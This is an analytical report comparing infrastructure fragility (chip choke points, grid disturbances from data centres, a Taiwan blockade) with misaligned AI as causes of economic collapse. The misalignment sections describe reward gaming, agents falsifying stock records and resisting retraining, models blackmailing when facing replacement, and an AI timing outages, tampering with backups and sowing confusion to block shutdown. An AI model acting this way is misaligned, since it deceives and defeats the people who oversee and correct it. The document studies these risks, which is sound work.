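# Fragile infrastructure or misaligned AI: what would cause an AI-dependent economy to collapse

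## What the claim says and the terms it depends on

An AI-dependent economy is one that can no longer supply essential goods and services at normal levels without artificial intelligence. No country clearly has one yet, but insurers, financial regulators and AI researchers have begun to work out how such an economy might fail. One claim is that the cause of a collapse would be a shortage of chips, a power grid failure, or the loss of data centres, cloud services or workers who could do the job without AI, rather than AI systems acting on goals that their makers never intended.

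The phrase "rather than" joins two claims. The first is that infrastructure failure could cause a collapse. The second is that misaligned behaviour, meaning AI systems acting on unintended goals or habits, would not be the cause. Records of power cuts, chip shortages and cloud outages are relevant to the first claim, while the second depends on how AI systems behave and whether people can correct them. A reader can accept the first and doubt the second, because evidence that infrastructure is fragile does not show what would trigger a collapse.

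### What counts as a collapse

Collapse here means a large, economy-wide fall in the supply of essential goods and services (food, water, electricity, medical care, a working payment system) that lasts for months or longer. There is no agreed threshold for how large the fall must be, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Duration matters more, because warehouse stocks, savings and improvisation can get a country through a week of shortages but probably not through several months.

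An outage is shorter and narrower than a collapse. A cloud service goes down, for example, and its customers lose a day's work before engineers restore it. In a recession, output and employment fall, sometimes for years, but shops stay stocked and the power stays on. A market crash wipes out the value of shares, so investors in AI companies could lose most of their money while every data centre kept working. Any of these could grow into a collapse, but anyone who claims that one would has to explain how.

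*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves "irreversible civilizational collapse" for a permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human future. Collapse in the sense used here is much less severe, and an economy could be working again five years later. The paper warns that showing AI could cause severe disruption does not prove the extreme outcome. Similarly, a record of outages is not enough to show that an economy would collapse.

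### The supply chain behind one AI answer

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an AI system about drug stocks and gets an answer two seconds later. The supply chain behind that answer starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses them to make processors designed by other companies, above all Nvidia in the United States. Other factories make the memory chips, which store the numbers that make up the AI model and feed them to the processor. The processor can do very little without these chips.

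Server makers combine processors and memory into servers, and operators install thousands of these in data centres, which need a steady supply of electricity and cooling. A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud rents out compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its model on that capacity and sells access to the model. Often another company builds the product that the pharmacist sees.

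Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to document who supplies whom. They call an organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that make the other's AI work possible, and "downstream" if it receives them. Their software collected more than 13,000 public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026 and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The result looks more like a web than a chain. A cloud company may also train models, and sometimes one firm invests in a second that invests in a third that invests in the first. The map has gaps because public documents leave out private deals and the searches started from 36 large model providers. It also doesn't record how long a customer could manage without a supplier.

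Failures in different links affect AI services at very different speeds. If a chip factory stops, existing data centres keep running, but new capacity and replacement parts become scarce over months and years. If the grid or a cloud service fails and the backups fail too, AI services stop almost at once, though engineers can often restore them fairly soon. A collapse requires a loss that people feel quickly and cannot repair quickly, and it is not obvious that the failure of any one link would cause such a loss.

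A choke point is a supplier, place or material that most of an industry depends on and that has no quick substitute. Substitutability, which is how easily another supplier, another method or human labour could replace a lost input, therefore matters as much as market share. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the research by about a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defined a closely related term, single point of failure, as "a part in a larger system whose failure disrupts the entire system".

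The definition of a single point of failure is followed by the example of an AI system with a central role in the economy, whose malfunction could cause disruption across society. The standard example is therefore a faulty model rather than a data centre outage. A model that thousands of firms share can fail them all by going offline or by staying online and doing the wrong thing, so evidence that the industry is concentrated supports both sides of the argument. Bengio also found no established method for modelling how such failures would spread through society, which is a reason to be less confident about the size of the damage.

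Insurers have had to draw finer distinctions because they lose money when many customers claim at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) classifies dependence on a few cloud companies under single points of failure. It uses "correlation" for cases where one outside event, such as a court ruling that widens liability for everyone, harms separate AI deployments together. It uses "systemic risk" for problems that arise when different companies' AI systems interact. This report uses "correlated failure" more broadly, to mean many systems failing at once because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. Even a single provider has some protection against it, because providers maintain several families of models that tend to fail in different ways.

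### How widely businesses use AI at the end of 2026

In the Census Bureau survey of 19 October to 1 November 2026, 24.2% of American businesses with employees said they use AI, 61.9% said they do not and 13.9% did not know, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. A year earlier, 17.3% said they used it, according to the Census series in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The "do not know" share had jumped by more than four points around the time the Bureau, following an executive order, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence", though nobody has shown that the new wording caused the jump.

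Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six successive surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, against 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50. Weighting by employment also raises the rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, found that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20.3% of all firms and 52.1% of large ones used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному*.

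*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the Census numbers with two much higher figures. In a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. In payment data from the finance company Ramp, 55.9% of the businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026. The three sources measure different things. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, and a payment to an AI company does not show that anybody used the product.

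None of these figures measures dependence, and the limited evidence on depth of use suggests that use was shallow at the start of the year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Their firms used AI in 69% of cases, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Use has deepened since, at least in big companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports McKinsey's survey from May and June, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, compared with 27% a year before. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that across respondents from organisations of all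 sizes, only 3% reported scaling agents in manufacturing and 12% in IT.

So the claim concerns a future economy. It is hard to estimate how far off that economy is from the percentage of firms that use AI, because a firm that uses AI every day might manage well without it. A firm that answers "no" might also rely on a bank or software supplier that couldn't operate without AI.

### Misaligned behaviour and agency

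*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The definition does not require malice or consciousness. Developers train a modern AI model by rewarding some outputs over others, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so its tendencies can differ from the ones they wanted.

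An AI system can become misaligned because its reward was a poor measure of the real aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a suitable reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

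Agency is the capacity to plan and act towards a goal over many steps. People have fewer chances to step in when an agent places an order, moves money or changes a setting than when a chatbot gives a bad answer, which someone can read and throw away. The harm that a misaligned agent could do depends heavily on what it can reach, what it has permission to do and how critical the affected systems are. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems.

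Misaligned behaviour is easy to confuse with other kinds of failure. Suppose an AI agent balances supply and demand on a regional power grid, and the balance goes badly wrong. A programmer's conversion error might have made the agent read kilowatts as megawatts, which is a software bug. An attacker might have hidden instructions in a web page that the agent consulted (prompt injection), which is human misuse even though the agent issued the harmful commands. The data centre might have lost power, stopping the agent, which is infrastructure failure. Or the developers might have rewarded the agent for keeping the number of recorded alarms low, which taught it to suppress alarms. Only this last case is misaligned behaviour. For the first hour, control room staff might not be able to tell which of the four had happened.

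A rough test for misalignment is whether the system would do the same thing again with every part working as built and nobody interfering, as the alarm-suppressing agent would. The test doesn't settle every case. Researchers describe a language model's confident falsehoods both as a defect and as a habit instilled by training. Bengio and colleagues put reliability failures and loss of control under one heading, "malfunctions", and treat malicious use separately, so a count of AI malfunctions is little guide to how many involved misalignment.

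They also describe a "passive" loss of control, in which society comes to rely on AI for so many decisions that people can no longer take them back. This fits neither side of the claim well, because it could happen without any system misbehaving or any infrastructure failing.

### Trigger, spread and failed recovery

A collapse has three stages: an initial failure, its spread through the economy, and the loss of realistic ways to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each stage needs its own explanation and that evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

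An invented example shows why. Some years from now, AI agents do nearly all the ordering and lorry scheduling for a country's food wholesalers. A flood wrecks two substations and cuts power to the data centres that serve half the wholesalers. The trigger is plainly an infrastructure failure.

The other wholesalers' agents are still running. In training, their developers scored them on how rarely a shelf went empty, and the agents learned to protect their score by reserving far more stock than their shops can sell and recording the surplus as already sold. Within a week, this misaligned behaviour spreads the failure to towns that never lost power, where shops run out of food.

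Engineers restore the data centres after nine days, but by then nobody trusts the stock records. Years earlier, the wholesalers had saved on wages by dismissing the planners who could have rebuilt the records by hand. That decision had looked sensible, but because of it the recovery fails and deliveries stay far below normal for five months.

Without any one of the three causes, the country would probably have a bad few weeks instead of a collapse. Infrastructure, rather than misaligned AI, was the cause of the collapse's trigger but not of its spread, so the claim is incomplete until its defender says which stage it refers to. Estimating each cause's share would take a separate calculation.

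### Who takes which side

Few authors, if any, defend the full "rather than" claim. People who work on keeping essential services running come closest. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which deals with British financial regulation, treats reliance on a few model and cloud providers as a source of systemic fragility, and cites the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in support. Yet it lists systematic bias as well as loss of service among the things that could go wrong with a widely used model. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that building AI into infrastructure could let local disruptions cascade into previously unconnected areas. It also allows that AI behaviour could play a part, if several systems with different aims interact unpredictably.

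Researchers who worry most about misaligned AI disagree about how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Neither position implies that the infrastructure is sound. Other people would attribute a collapse to something else, such as deliberate attackers or the circular financing among AI companies that worries some of the economists Cen and colleagues cite.

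The dangers are more often listed together than ranked. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) names two new systemic risks without ranking them: AI agents that all behave alike, and critical functions that all depend on a few providers. Sienicki and Sienicki treat autonomous misalignment and dependence on critical infrastructure as distinct pathways that can interact.

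## The case that fragile infrastructure is the main danger

According to the infrastructure case, competition rewards the cheapest and best producers, so a handful of firms and places end up supplying everyone. Their customers stop paying for alternatives and let go of the people who could manage without those suppliers. Then a familiar kind of shock, such as a failed power line or a blocked sea route, does damage far out of proportion to its size. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its developers intended.

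### Critics, analysts and a story from 1909

Critics of the AI building boom make this case most forcefully. Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* argues that AI is more like heavy industry than social media, because each new user requires more computing power, and so more electricity and raw materials. It calls the supply chain "a hyper-fragile system of critical choke points". An essay in The Atlantic, *Welcome to a Multidimensional Economic Disaster* (2026), notes that key materials come from or pass through just a few places. It adds that AI companies seem to have put speed ahead of spare suppliers and the physical security of data centres. Both pieces were written with the war in Iran in mind, which threatened the industry through the routes that Epoch AI lists: energy shocks, helium shortages and attacks on the Gulf states.

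Both also use "dependent" differently from this report. In the Atlantic essay, the economy depends on AI because AI investment produced practically all American growth in late 2025, and the collapse Truthdig describes comes largely through debt-financed investment. Such an economy could suffer badly if the investment stopped, but its hospitals and food shops would still have what they need to operate. The choke points these critics identify are therefore useful to the infrastructure case, but their account of what happens next mostly supports a different argument.

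Supply-chain analysts are more careful about the mechanism. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, start from an economic theory named after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Some products need every one of their inputs, and plenty of one cannot make up for the lack of another. The paper scores five inputs to large AI models (compute, data, talent, capital and energy) from 0 to 1 for vulnerability, and combines the scores V₁ to V₅ as follows:

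Vulnerability = 1 − (1 − V₁)^a₁ × (1 − V₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^a₅

The weights a₁ to a₅ add up to 1. Because the terms multiply, a score of 1 on any input makes the index 1, however safe the other four are. For six leading developers, the index was 0.82, with energy at 0.90 and compute at 0.85.

The 82% is a score, not a probability. The energy score depends heavily on growth rates, and one of its parts reaches its maximum whenever AI's electricity use grows faster than world energy production. Such growth is a sign of strain, but it is weak evidence of how likely a blackout is. The index also concerns producing AI models rather than running them. A developer that lost its chip supplier might be unable to train its next model but still run its current one for years.

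E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops" contains most of the argument. People live alone in underground rooms where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. When the music develops odd noises and the bathwater starts to smell, they complain for a while and then get used to it. Eventually the committee in charge admits that the Mending Apparatus, which repairs everything else, needs repair itself. By then nobody understands the Machine as a whole, and when it stops, its inhabitants die. The Machine has no plan to harm them, although the Mending Apparatus does drag an escaping man back underground at one point. A short story isn't evidence, but this one clearly describes how recovery fails when the means of repair are part of the system that breaks.

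The political theorist Langdon Winner generalized the idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He argued that a society that adopts a technique must also supply everything the technique needs to work, and everything those things need in turn. A society with AI pharmacists therefore also has to maintain lithography machines and gas pipelines, whether or not anyone voted for that. Winner also suggested that groups could find out how dependent they are by agreeing to disconnect from chosen technologies for a while and observing what happens. A firm could switch off its AI for a week, and would probably learn more about its dependence than it could from any market-share figure.

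### Where the supply narrows

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. This is the tightest choke point in the supply chain by market share, but a halt at ASML would affect users slowly because chipmakers would keep using the machines they already own.

The next link is TSMC, which takes 70% of worldwide revenue from making chips to other companies' designs, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). Estimates for the most advanced chips vary widely, probably because the sources define "advanced" differently. Bloomberg Economics, using 2024 production capacity, puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (which calculate rather than store data) at 62%. Pirrone and colleagues put Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity at 92%. *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*, a Financial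 Times article reposted by Female Invest, credits TSMC alone with 90% of advanced semiconductors. The same article says TSMC makes virtually all of Nvidia's high-end AI chips, which may matter more for AI than any of these percentages.

Memory is a separate choke point. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make 80% of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. A server needs both kinds of chip, so Taiwan's factories can't replace South Korea's, or the other way round. Both countries also import nearly all of their fossil fuels, and Female Invest notes that much of the supply comes through the Strait of Hormuz, so closing the strait could put pressure on both at once.

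Nvidia holds 86% of the market for AI processors, according to Pirrone and colleagues, and buying from its rivals offers less protection than it seems to. Anthropic, for instance, uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which would help if Nvidia had problems. But TSMC manufactures the chips for all three, so this diversification doesn't protect against a failure at TSMC, where protection is most needed.

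AI developers depend on cloud companies for both funding and computing power. Pirrone and colleagues count $13.8 billion of Microsoft investment in OpenAI and $8 billion of Amazon investment in Anthropic, and say that moving to another cloud takes massive re-engineering. A customer that uses a model provider and a cloud company may therefore not have two independent suppliers, because the model provider may be unable to operate without the cloud company.

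Data centres also cluster geographically, and the largest cluster in the world is in Virginia, in the territory of the utility Dominion, according to Certrec's *Commercial Electricity Sales Have Soared in Virginia, Driven by Data Centers*. Each operator had good reasons to go there, namely the fibre-optic cables, the land and the power supply, but together they made a large share of the industry dependent on the same transmission lines.

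### What the supply-chain map measured

Market shares describe only one link at a time, but Cen and colleagues used their map of the industry to measure concentration across the whole network. They counted each documented tie between two companies once per month. The best-connected 10% of the 3,677 companies held about 80% of the ties.

To compare concentration across parts of the industry, they squared each company's share of the ties and added up the squares. One divided by that sum gives the number of companies with equal shares that would be just as concentrated. The 740 companies in computing and hardware were as concentrated as 18 equal ones, the 1,204 in AI models as about 28, and the 559 in data as about 38. Hardware was the most concentrated part of the network, as we would expect if the infrastructure case is right.

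The trend is harder to read, and little should rest on it. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and two of their measures, the share held by the top tenth and an index of inequality, have drifted upwards. But the equivalent number of equal-sized companies has also drifted upwards, which by their own definition means a more even spread. All three measures can rise together when the total number of companies grows.

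A bigger difficulty is that the number of ties a supplier has doesn't measure how much others depend on it. The study looked for choke points by sorting the network into clusters and counting each organisation's neighbours outside its own cluster. In computing and hardware, Nvidia came first with 165. TSMC came eighth with 27, just behind Intel and OpenAI, and ASML did not reach the top ten. A company that sells one irreplaceable machine to a handful of customers will look minor in a count of relationships. TSMC does come first on another of the study's measures, which ranks suppliers by how far upstream they are.

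Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of its best-connected members, but none of their five analyses removes a company to see what would happen. They also expect weighting the ties by revenue to show more concentration. The map therefore supports the first step of the infrastructure case, that supply has concentrated, but offers much less evidence for the other two.

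### Power, and data centres that leave the grid together

No one can stockpile a year's supply of electricity. A data centre that loses grid power runs on batteries for a short time, then on generators until the fuel runs out. In *Winter Storm Fern Lessons*, testimony to Congress, Robb (2026), chief executive of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), warned of more frequent and more serious long power disruptions, possibly with national consequences. The central problem was that demand for electricity was growing faster than supply.

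Data centres can also disturb the grid without using more power than planned. NERC's *Incident Review* describes a case from the evening of 10 July 2024, in an area that the grid operator PJM later identified as Dominion's territory in Virginia. A lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic equipment at each end of the line tried to switch it back on, as it should, and each attempt met the same fault. This caused six voltage dips over 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

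A data centre's backup system can cover a dip that short and then immediately return the load to the grid. But many operators had added a control that counts dips to detect an unreliable grid. Typically, after three dips within a minute, it moves the whole site to backup power until somebody switches it back by hand. The third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. Around 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and did not return for hours. The total drop in demand reached about 1,500 megawatts.

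A sudden loss of demand is a problem because generators keep producing unused power, which raises the grid's voltage and its frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 and settled in about four minutes. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, though operators had to bring the voltage down. They would also have had trouble if all that demand had returned at once.

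A similar event of about the same size followed in February 2025. Then, on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure disabled another 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, and about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid, nearly 4% of the load PJM was supplying. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, according to PJM (2026). This time the demand dropped in two waves. The voltage rose when the first data centres disconnected, and the higher voltage caused a second group to disconnect, roughly 1,100 megawatts by PJM's preliminary count.

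That second wave is probably the best evidence for the infrastructure case, because it shows a failure spreading. No AI system misbehaved, and the line's protection and the data centres' own equipment worked correctly. A commentary in POWER Magazine described the event as thousands of small successes happening at once. It is a clear example of correlated failure, in which many sites took the same sensible action for the same reason at the same moment.

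Sources disagree about how close it came to something worse. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, against a limit of 30. Uptime Intelligence's *Near miss highlights need for new grid codes* (2026) points out that such faults usually clear in milliseconds. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) warns that large, lengthy swings of this kind could cascade into blackouts, and counts 26 incidents of lost demand in Texas over two years. The grid coped each time, but the largest Virginia event more than doubled in size in two years, and nobody seems to know how large an event the grid could handle.

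Part of the reason is poor information. NERC examined about 33,300 megawatts of operating data-centre demand and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. In May 2026 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. NERC found that companies that run the grid generally lacked adequate procedures for these risks. The alert set out seven actions, including better models, fault recorders at data centres and direct lines of communication with their operators. Companies had to reply by August but did not have to carry out the actions.

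POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* reports that in July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees NERC, ordered it to file mandatory standards by the end of the year. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each sent the commission proposals in November. The most important rule here would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances, but it will probably not arrive until 2027. Wind and solar farms offer a hopeful precedent. They used to drop off the grid during minor faults in much the same way, and PJM and its members agreed voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

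The backup systems worked, and none of these events interrupted AI services, so far as the published accounts show. The danger they reveal is that data centres could disrupt the grid, and through it everyone who depends on it, including AI users. This danger is not specific to AI, because NERC's category also covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centres. AI mainly increases its scale. Forecasts that NERC collected suggest that large new users, most of them data centres, could add as much as 300,000 megawatts of demand between 2028 and 2030, though developers announce many projects that they never build.

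### What a blockade or war over Taiwan would cost

Most attention to a potential chip supply shock focuses on Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics modelled a Chinese blockade of the island and a war that draws in the United States, assuming for simplicity that each lasts a year. It considered both unlikely for now.

The model starts with the loss of Taiwan's chips, which removes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. The modellers assume that industries which build chips into their products cut output roughly in line with the shortage, because a car can't be finished if it lacks one essential chip. They then use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate losses among suppliers, such as the metal producers that sell to carmakers. The model also includes lost trade, but where missing chips and lost exports both hit an industry,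 it counts only the larger loss. A separate model adds the effect of a financial scare.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | down 60% | down 75% outside China |
| Output of cars, machinery and other goods with older chips | down 30% | down 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | 50% tariffs | stops entirely |
| World GDP in the first year | down 5.3% | down 9.6% (about $10.6 trillion) |
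| US GDP | down 3.2% | down 6.6% |
| China's GDP | down 8.9% | down 11% |

Bloomberg Economics attributes the blockade losses largely to chips, and to a lesser extent to trade tensions, without giving a percentage for each. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3% of world output, which coincidentally matches the figure for the blockade loss. If their output fell by 30% to 60%, the direct loss would be roughly 1.6% to 3.2% of world output. The rest of the blockade loss must come from knock-on effects in other industries, from trade and from financial markets. The share due to chips is harder to isolate in the war scenario, because trade between the two largest economies also stops.

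The result is sensitive to the assumption that manufacturers can't work around a missing chip. Stockpiles would reduce the loss. But if every chip-dependent factory stopped, Bloomberg Economics estimates that the loss from a war would exceed 15% of world GDP. Its previous model, which The Columbian carried in 2024, assumed an 85% fall in advanced electronics in a war, partly because it also cut off most South Korean production. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, estimates a much smaller loss from a blockade, at $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output.

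Even the higher blockade estimate would mean a severe recession, not a collapse as this report defines it. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) compares a loss of about 5% to the downturns of 2008–09 and the Covid-19 pandemic. Food, water and electricity mostly remained available during both. A loss of nearly 10% would be much worse than either.

These estimates also leave out almost all the effects specific to an AI-dependent economy. The model follows chips into physical products such as phones, cars and machinery, but not into data centres and on to the firms that buy AI services. The analysis mentions only that a market crash and a slump in AI investment could add to the American losses. Nobody appears to have estimated the effect on firms that buy AI services, so the Taiwan figures alone do not show that an AI-dependent economy would collapse.

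The Taiwan scenario does support the infrastructure case on recovery time. Chip stocks would run out within weeks. If the factories came through a blockade intact but idle, restarting exports could take months. If they did not survive, Pirrone and colleagues estimate that each new one would take more than $20 billion and five years to build, and Chatham House says that alternative sources of supply will take decades to build. The second estimate covers a whole industry, including its suppliers and skilled staff, rather than a single factory. Both periods easily meet the "months or longer" in the definition of a collapse.

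### Scarcity and stoppage

A halt in chip production takes effect slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's data centres hold 100 units of computing capacity and customers want exactly 100. Production then stops for a year, during which 10% of the chips wear out or fail and demand doubles. The remaining 90 units meet 45% of the new demand of 200. In general, the share of demand met is (1 − r) ÷ g, where r is the fraction of chips that retire and g is the factor by which demand grows.

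Nearly all of the 55% shortfall comes from growth in demand. If demand stayed flat, the same halt would leave 90% of it covered. Even with that growth, everyone who relied on AI at the start of the year could in principle keep nine-tenths of what they had, and most of the unmet demand would be for uses that did not exist then. Software might also become more efficient. If developers halved the computing needed for each task, coverage would rise to 90%.

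The effect on essential services then depends on who gets the scarce capacity. Prices would rise, and a trading firm might outbid a hospital. Governments could intervene, as they do with fuel and medicines, and would have months to do so. If the halt continued for a second year at the same rates, the 81 units left would meet only about 20% of a demand for 400. But demand would be unlikely to keep doubling, because few firms would build new operations around a service they could not buy.

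A power failure or the loss of a data centre leaves no time for rationing. If the backup also fails, essential users lose service along with everyone else. Engineers can often restore service within hours or days, though, as they did after the Microsoft outage and most others like it.

The infrastructure case is strongest when a long halt in chip production coincides with the loss of a data centre, since neither easily causes a collapse by itself. Suppose chip production has been down for a year, every working processor is busy, and a flood then wrecks a large data centre. In a normal year, its customers would move to spare capacity elsewhere while the operator ordered new equipment. With no spare capacity and no equipment to order, an outage that might have lasted a week lasts until the chip factories recover.

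For chip exports to stop in the same period that power stations and data centres are damaged, two rare events would have to coincide or a single event would have to cause both. A war could cause both, but Bloomberg Economics did not model such a war. Its scenario assumes that neither the United States nor China strikes the other's homeland.

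## The case that misaligned AI behaviour is the main danger

People who think misaligned AI is the greater danger argue that, like bad luck or a war, it could make several failures coincide. A capable AI system pursuing a goal that nobody meant to give it could cause them all and then obstruct repairs. Proponents of this view have to explain where such a goal would come from and how the system would gain enough power to do so much damage.

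### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument into premises and estimated how likely each was to come true by 2070, assuming the earlier ones did. He was writing about AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they model what more power would let them do.

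| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
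| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A collapse would do far more than $1 trillion of damage, about a tenth of what Bloomberg Economics expects a war over Taiwan to cost, but it would be much less bad than the permanent loss of human power. The first four of Carlsmith's original estimates multiply to about 14%, so on those numbers the chance of a collapse caused by power-seeking AI is at most that, and could be a good deal lower.

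The first two premises look more likely now than when Carlsmith wrote, because companies already sell agents that plan over many steps and compete hard to improve them. Most of the dispute is about the two premises he gave only a 40% probability each: that safe systems are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones, and that the damage would grow until people lost power altogether.

### How training could produce the wrong goal

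Developers can reward only what they can measure, and training strengthens whatever behaviour produces a high score. On most training tasks, a system scores well by doing what the developers want, so they can't tell from the scores whether it has learned to pursue what they want or a high score. These two goals lead to different behaviour when the system could score higher by cheating.

*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces three lectures that AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in November 2026. According to Wiblin's summary, Christiano thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties don't reliably stop this, and some models have learned to cheat more cleverly instead. This makes sense because developers can only punish cheating that somebody notices, so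 penalties reinforce concealment as well as honesty.

An unintended goal can be harmless, but it becomes dangerous if the system can serve it by gaining resources and avoiding correction. In the invented example of the food wholesalers, agents hoarded stock to protect their scores. Such an agent would score higher still if it controlled more warehouses, and lower if its developers retrained it to share, so it would have reason to acquire warehouses and resist retraining even without a survival instinct.

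Many other goals have the same implications, but whether a system acts on them depends on the system and its constraints. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. For instance, an agent whose task ends in ten minutes has little reason to acquire resources it could only use later.

People who accept this reasoning vary widely in how confident they are. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They think an AI far more capable than humans would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. They expect human extinction if developers build such an AI with anything like current methods. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, treats the technical part of the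 problem as solvable and describes how he thinks people might solve it.

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, dispute this argument's interpretation of the evidence. In simulated tests, many language models have resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or conflicting goals, and some researchers see this as an early sign of dangerous agency. Sornette and colleagues think the models are reproducing human behaviour from their training text, which is full of cooperation but also contains ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps. Blackmail imposes terms by putting a price on silence. People have often used it when they held a secret and had few other options, so a model in the same position generates it too.

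If this is right, a model might behave badly under pressure and normally once the pressure lifts. Such a model would be unlikely to carry out a plan that takes years, so the objection weakens the case that AI would deliberately take over. It does much less to rule out a collapse, because blackmail under pressure is still misaligned behaviour as this report defines it, and thousands of agents might come under the same pressure in the same week. Sornette and colleagues themselves expect safeguards to become less reliable as speed, scale and stakes increase.

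The argument also depends on people giving such systems real power. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, replies to those who think nobody would. Trading algorithms contributed to the 2010 "flash crash", in which markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch nuclear weapons automatically if its leaders were dead. These examples show that institutions will let machines make very consequential decisions. However, neither system had goals of its own, and markets recovered most of their losses the same day.

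### Why an opponent could be worse than a breakdown

The most direct reply to the infrastructure case is that a capable misaligned system might choose when to cause a failure, cause it in many places and then obstruct the recovery. When a transformer burns out, the broken equipment doesn't interfere with repairs, and the utility, its customers and the government all want the power back, even if they argue about who should get it first.

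Backups protect mainly against accidents, because a misaligned AI could choose when to fail. Suppose a hospital has two independent backups for its AI service, each out of action 1% of the time. Both are out at once for about 53 minutes a year, so a failure at a random moment has a one in 10,000 chance of happening when neither is available. A misaligned AI that could monitor both backups could wait for such a moment, and one that could tamper with them wouldn't need to wait.

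Copies of one misaligned model could act in thousands of firms at once and could resist correction. Shared equipment can also fail widely, as when data centres in Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time, but the operators who corrected that imbalance had nothing working against them.

An opponent may make the most difference during recovery. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's concern that an AI system could recruit human allies or play people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the system could spread confusion about what was happening. The public might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company, and a government unsure of public support may hesitate.

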